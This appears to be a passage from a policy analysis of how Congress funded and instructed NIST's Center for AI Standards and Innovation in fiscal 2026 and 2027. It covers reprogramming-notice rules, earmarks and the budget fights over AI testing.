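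The department was still slow to answer the subcommittee. NOAA's spending plan had arrived the night before, and Van Hollen said this made Lutnick "one out of four" on his outstanding requests. The letters Van Hollen now complained about concerned Lutnick's connection to Jeffrey Epstein and a government stake in a rare earths company. He did not raise the 2025 dismissals again. Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked how states could comply with a presidential order on their AI laws. No senator asked about CAISI, its staff or its leadership.

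## What the committee reports and the spending law required, July 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July the Senate appropriators finished their first spending bill for NIST since the dismissals.

Moran submitted the committee's report on 17 July. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) uses the new name, CAISI, but puts the center's instructions under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations". The committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 10, according to its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*.

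### The Senate committee's instructions on AI testing

The committee provided $6 million for CAISI and kept NIST's other AI research at its fiscal 2024 level. The institute's 2024 figure of $10 million was a ceiling, while the committee's $6 million was not, so CAISI would not necessarily have been worse off.

The committee directed NIST to prioritise testing AI capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security as areas of concern. Appropriators usually write "directs" when they expect an agency to do something and "encourages" when they would only like it to. The testing was to include red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. The committee had a Republican majority, and it endorsed the institute's most safety-focused work a month after the administration had removed the word "safety"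 from the institute's name.

The committee encouraged but did not require NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before their release, and to work towards running such tests with companies during fiscal 2026. A firmer instruction would have achieved little on its own, because it would have bound NIST and not the companies.

The committee also added to NIST's workload. It directed NIST to assess the capabilities and security risks of advanced models from foreign adversaries, including China, and to publish regular unclassified findings. NIST had an agreement with a nonprofit, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, to develop tools that screen orders for synthetic genetic material. The committee told NIST to concentrate on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It also encouraged NIST to hold a prize competition within a year on ways to identify AI-generated content.

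None of these passages included a staffing level for CAISI or a request that NIST report how many people it had left to do the work. The committee did ask the Census Bureau, another part of Commerce, for quarterly figures on its facilities and some categories of employee, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). Similar figures from NIST would have shown whether the testing instructions were realistic.

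### Tighter notice rules in the Senate report

The committee also strengthened both notice rules that Van Hollen had cited in his letters. It told agencies to give 90 days' written notice of a reduction in force, up from the 30 days requested in the 2024 explanatory statement. It described a new version of Section 505 that lowered the threshold from 10 percent to 5 percent and lengthened the notice period from 15 days to 30.

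In its report, the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that it expected agencies to report "any items that are subject to interpretation" under Section 505. This bears directly on the dispute of early 2025, because whether a mass dismissal counts as a reprogramming is plainly open to interpretation. An agency that followed the instruction would notify the committee before arguing about the statute. But the instruction is in the report rather than the statute, so an agency that did not want to notify the committee could still rely on the statute's text.

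The committee responded more forcefully to the missing spending plan that Moran had raised with Lutnick in June. The 2025 funding law had required agencies to send plans to the appropriators, and the committee found that Commerce, NASA and the National Science Foundation had "failed to provide substantive spending plans". It therefore limited their power to transfer money between accounts, as a penalty for withholding financial information rather than for dismissing staff. The limit gave Commerce a practical reason to cooperate, because an agency that cannot move money easily has more trouble covering unexpected costs.

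The committee also wanted the department's chief financial officer to brief it in person on the first day of each quarter. It asked NIST for a detailed spending plan showing the resources for each "program, project, or activity" in the agency's highest-priority laboratory work. Section 505 uses the same phrase for the units its percentages apply to. If NIST listed CAISI separately in the plan, the appropriators could more easily argue that a cut to CAISI alone required notice.

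### The rules that became law

Congress did not finish the bill before fiscal 2026 began. After a 43-day government shutdown, it passed temporary funding that ran until 30 January 2026, COSSA reported. The House passed the final package 397 to 28 and the Senate passed it 82 to 15, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* by the budget tracker fedbudgetguy. Trump signed it on 23 January.

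The stricter version of Section 505 survived. The bill's text in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) requires 30 days' notice of a reprogramming that cuts either a programme's funding or "numbers of personnel" by 5 percent. It also requires notice of a reprogramming of any size that reorganises or renames an office. Unlike the committee's report, these provisions bind the department.

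The new 5 percent threshold is about 170 people at NIST, if its staff is still near the 3,400 of early 2025. The 73 dismissals of March 2025 would have fallen well short of this threshold too. The lower figure matters most for small units. If CAISI counts as a separate activity and has 20 employees, losing one person would reach 5 percent.

However, Congress kept the condition that had weakened Van Hollen's case. Section 505 still restricts only money that an agency spends "through a reprogramming of funds", so Commerce could argue that a dismissal alone is not a reprogramming.

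The same law has a stronger provision for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work. The commission may not carry out any "workforce repositioning, restructuring, or reorganization" until it has notified the appropriators. This provision covers workforce changes directly. The paragraphs that fund NIST have no equivalent, although one would have addressed the weakness that the 2025 dismissals exposed.

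Section 507 of the law also requires Commerce to report its unspent balances every quarter, which could help the committees find out whether it has moved money. But the reports cover whole accounts, and CAISI is a very small part of NIST's research account, so savings from its vacant posts would be hard to see.

Only the Senate report included the 90-day notice of layoffs. According to COSSA, the negotiators specified that directions in the House and Senate reports apply to the final agreement unless it provides otherwise. The 90-day notice and the instructions on catastrophic risks and testing before release therefore carried over unless the negotiators changed them. The notice covers only a reduction in force, so it would not stop the department from dismissing probationary employees as it did in 2025.

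### More money for NIST and less for its laboratories

NIST's total appropriation rose about 60 percent, from $1.157 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.847 billion in fiscal 2026. Most of the new money was for earmarks, which here are projects outside NIST chosen by members of Congress. The 2025 law funded no earmarks. In 2026 they took up almost a third of the research account, which also pays for NIST's laboratories and CAISI.

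| NIST research account | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $857.2 million | $1,249.2 million | +$392.1 million |
| Members' outside projects | None | $405.3 million | +$405.3 million |
| Left for NIST's own programmes | $857.2 million | $843.9 million | −$13.3 million |

The projects thus took slightly more than the whole increase, which left NIST's own programmes with a cut of about 1.5 percent before inflation. NIST cannot use the project money to replace staff, because the law prohibits transferring it to any other purpose. A further $257.9 million of the construction budget went to members' projects.

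Congress spared the laboratories a larger cut. Federal Budget IQ put the research account $492 million above Trump's request, which implies he asked for about $757 million. NIST's own programmes received roughly $87 million more than he requested.

The joint explanatory statement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. NIST could meet the $55 million minimum by funding AI research elsewhere in its laboratories while giving CAISI only a small part of the $10 million. The final figure for CAISI was higher than the Senate's $6 million but gave it less assurance of funding. It matched the maximum that Congress had set for the institute two years earlier.

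A ceiling also makes Section 505 harder to apply. If Congress had given CAISI a fixed $10 million, a reprogramming that cut $500,000 would have reached the 5 percent threshold. With only a ceiling, NIST can allot less at the start of the year and argue that it has not reduced anything.

Congress gave firmer protection to programmes that had more defenders. The law itself reserves $175 million for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which senators had defended at the June 2025 hearing. At the National Science Foundation, the negotiators limited cuts to any research directorate to 5 percent below its 2024 level. CAISI had neither a line in NIST's part of the law nor a guaranteed minimum.

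In 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led a letter supporting higher funding for NIST, which two dozen advocacy organisations, academic institutions and AI companies signed. ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the final law as evidence that both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI". That is a generous reading for NIST, since funding for its own research programmes had fallen.

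Van Hollen presented the law mainly as a defence of agencies other than NIST. His office's *Van Hollen Statement on Senate Passage of Commerce, Justice, Science* highlights the FBI's headquarters, NASA's Goddard centre and NOAA.

### The proposals for fiscal 2027

The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 again proposed large cuts to research. It would have given the science agencies in the CJS bill, chiefly NASA and the National Science Foundation, 31.3 percent less than in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. That figure does not include NIST, which is in the Commerce part of the bill.

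The 54 percent cut that Van Hollen cited for NIST overstates the threat to its staff, because presidents do not normally request money for members' local projects. If Van Hollen was comparing the request with NIST's full 2026 appropriation, the cut came to about $1 billion, and the projects accounted for roughly two-thirds of it. The request was still a serious threat to staff, because the rest of NIST would have lost over a quarter of its money.

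The House Appropriations Committee reported its bill, submitted by Harold Rogers of Kentucky, on 15 May 2026. According to the committee's Democrats, the bill kept the manufacturing programme at $175 million, although the administration had again requested no money for it.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the separate House bill that would establish CAISI by law and authorise its funding, Roll Call reported. An authorisation permits Congress to provide money but does not supply any, so CAISI would still depend on the appropriators each year.

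CAISI also had trouble keeping a director while Congress considered these bills. Section 505 offers little protection against such turnover, because replacing a director does not reduce the number of personnel, even if it disrupts everyone else's work.

The Senate committee did not publish its own bill until 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year, when it released the bill with four others, each with an explanatory statement (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The text was a draft "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which members debate and amend a bill. It was still dated June and had blanks for the bill and report numbers. Its instructions therefore had less standing than those of July 2025, which the committee had adopted by a vote.

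The draft provides $1.1 billion for NIST, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is about 40 percent below the 2026 total. Without members' projects, NIST received about $1.18 billion in 2026, so the decrease would be closer to 7 percent if the $1.1 billion also excludes them. The Republican summary lists AI among the fields the money would support but gives no amount for CAISI.

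*Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a 19 November analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, found that the Senate drafts kept most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels. The drafts also added or strengthened requirements for agencies to report to Congress, including on their spending plans.

The foundation's account of the National Science Foundation shows why the senators wanted stronger rules. In their new draft, they criticised the administration for breaking the earlier limit on cuts to individual directorates. The final 2026 agreement had set that limit as a specific number. NIST's instructions on AI testing are much less exact, so it would be harder to prove that the department had ignored them. The senators also expressed alarm that the administration had dismissed the entire National Science Board, which oversees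 the National Science Foundation.

Temporary government funding expires on 11 December 2026. When the Stand Up for Science Foundation published its analysis, negotiators had not agreed on the funding levels or the protective language. The administration had meanwhile asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernise air traffic control, and within five days raised the request to $50.1 billion.
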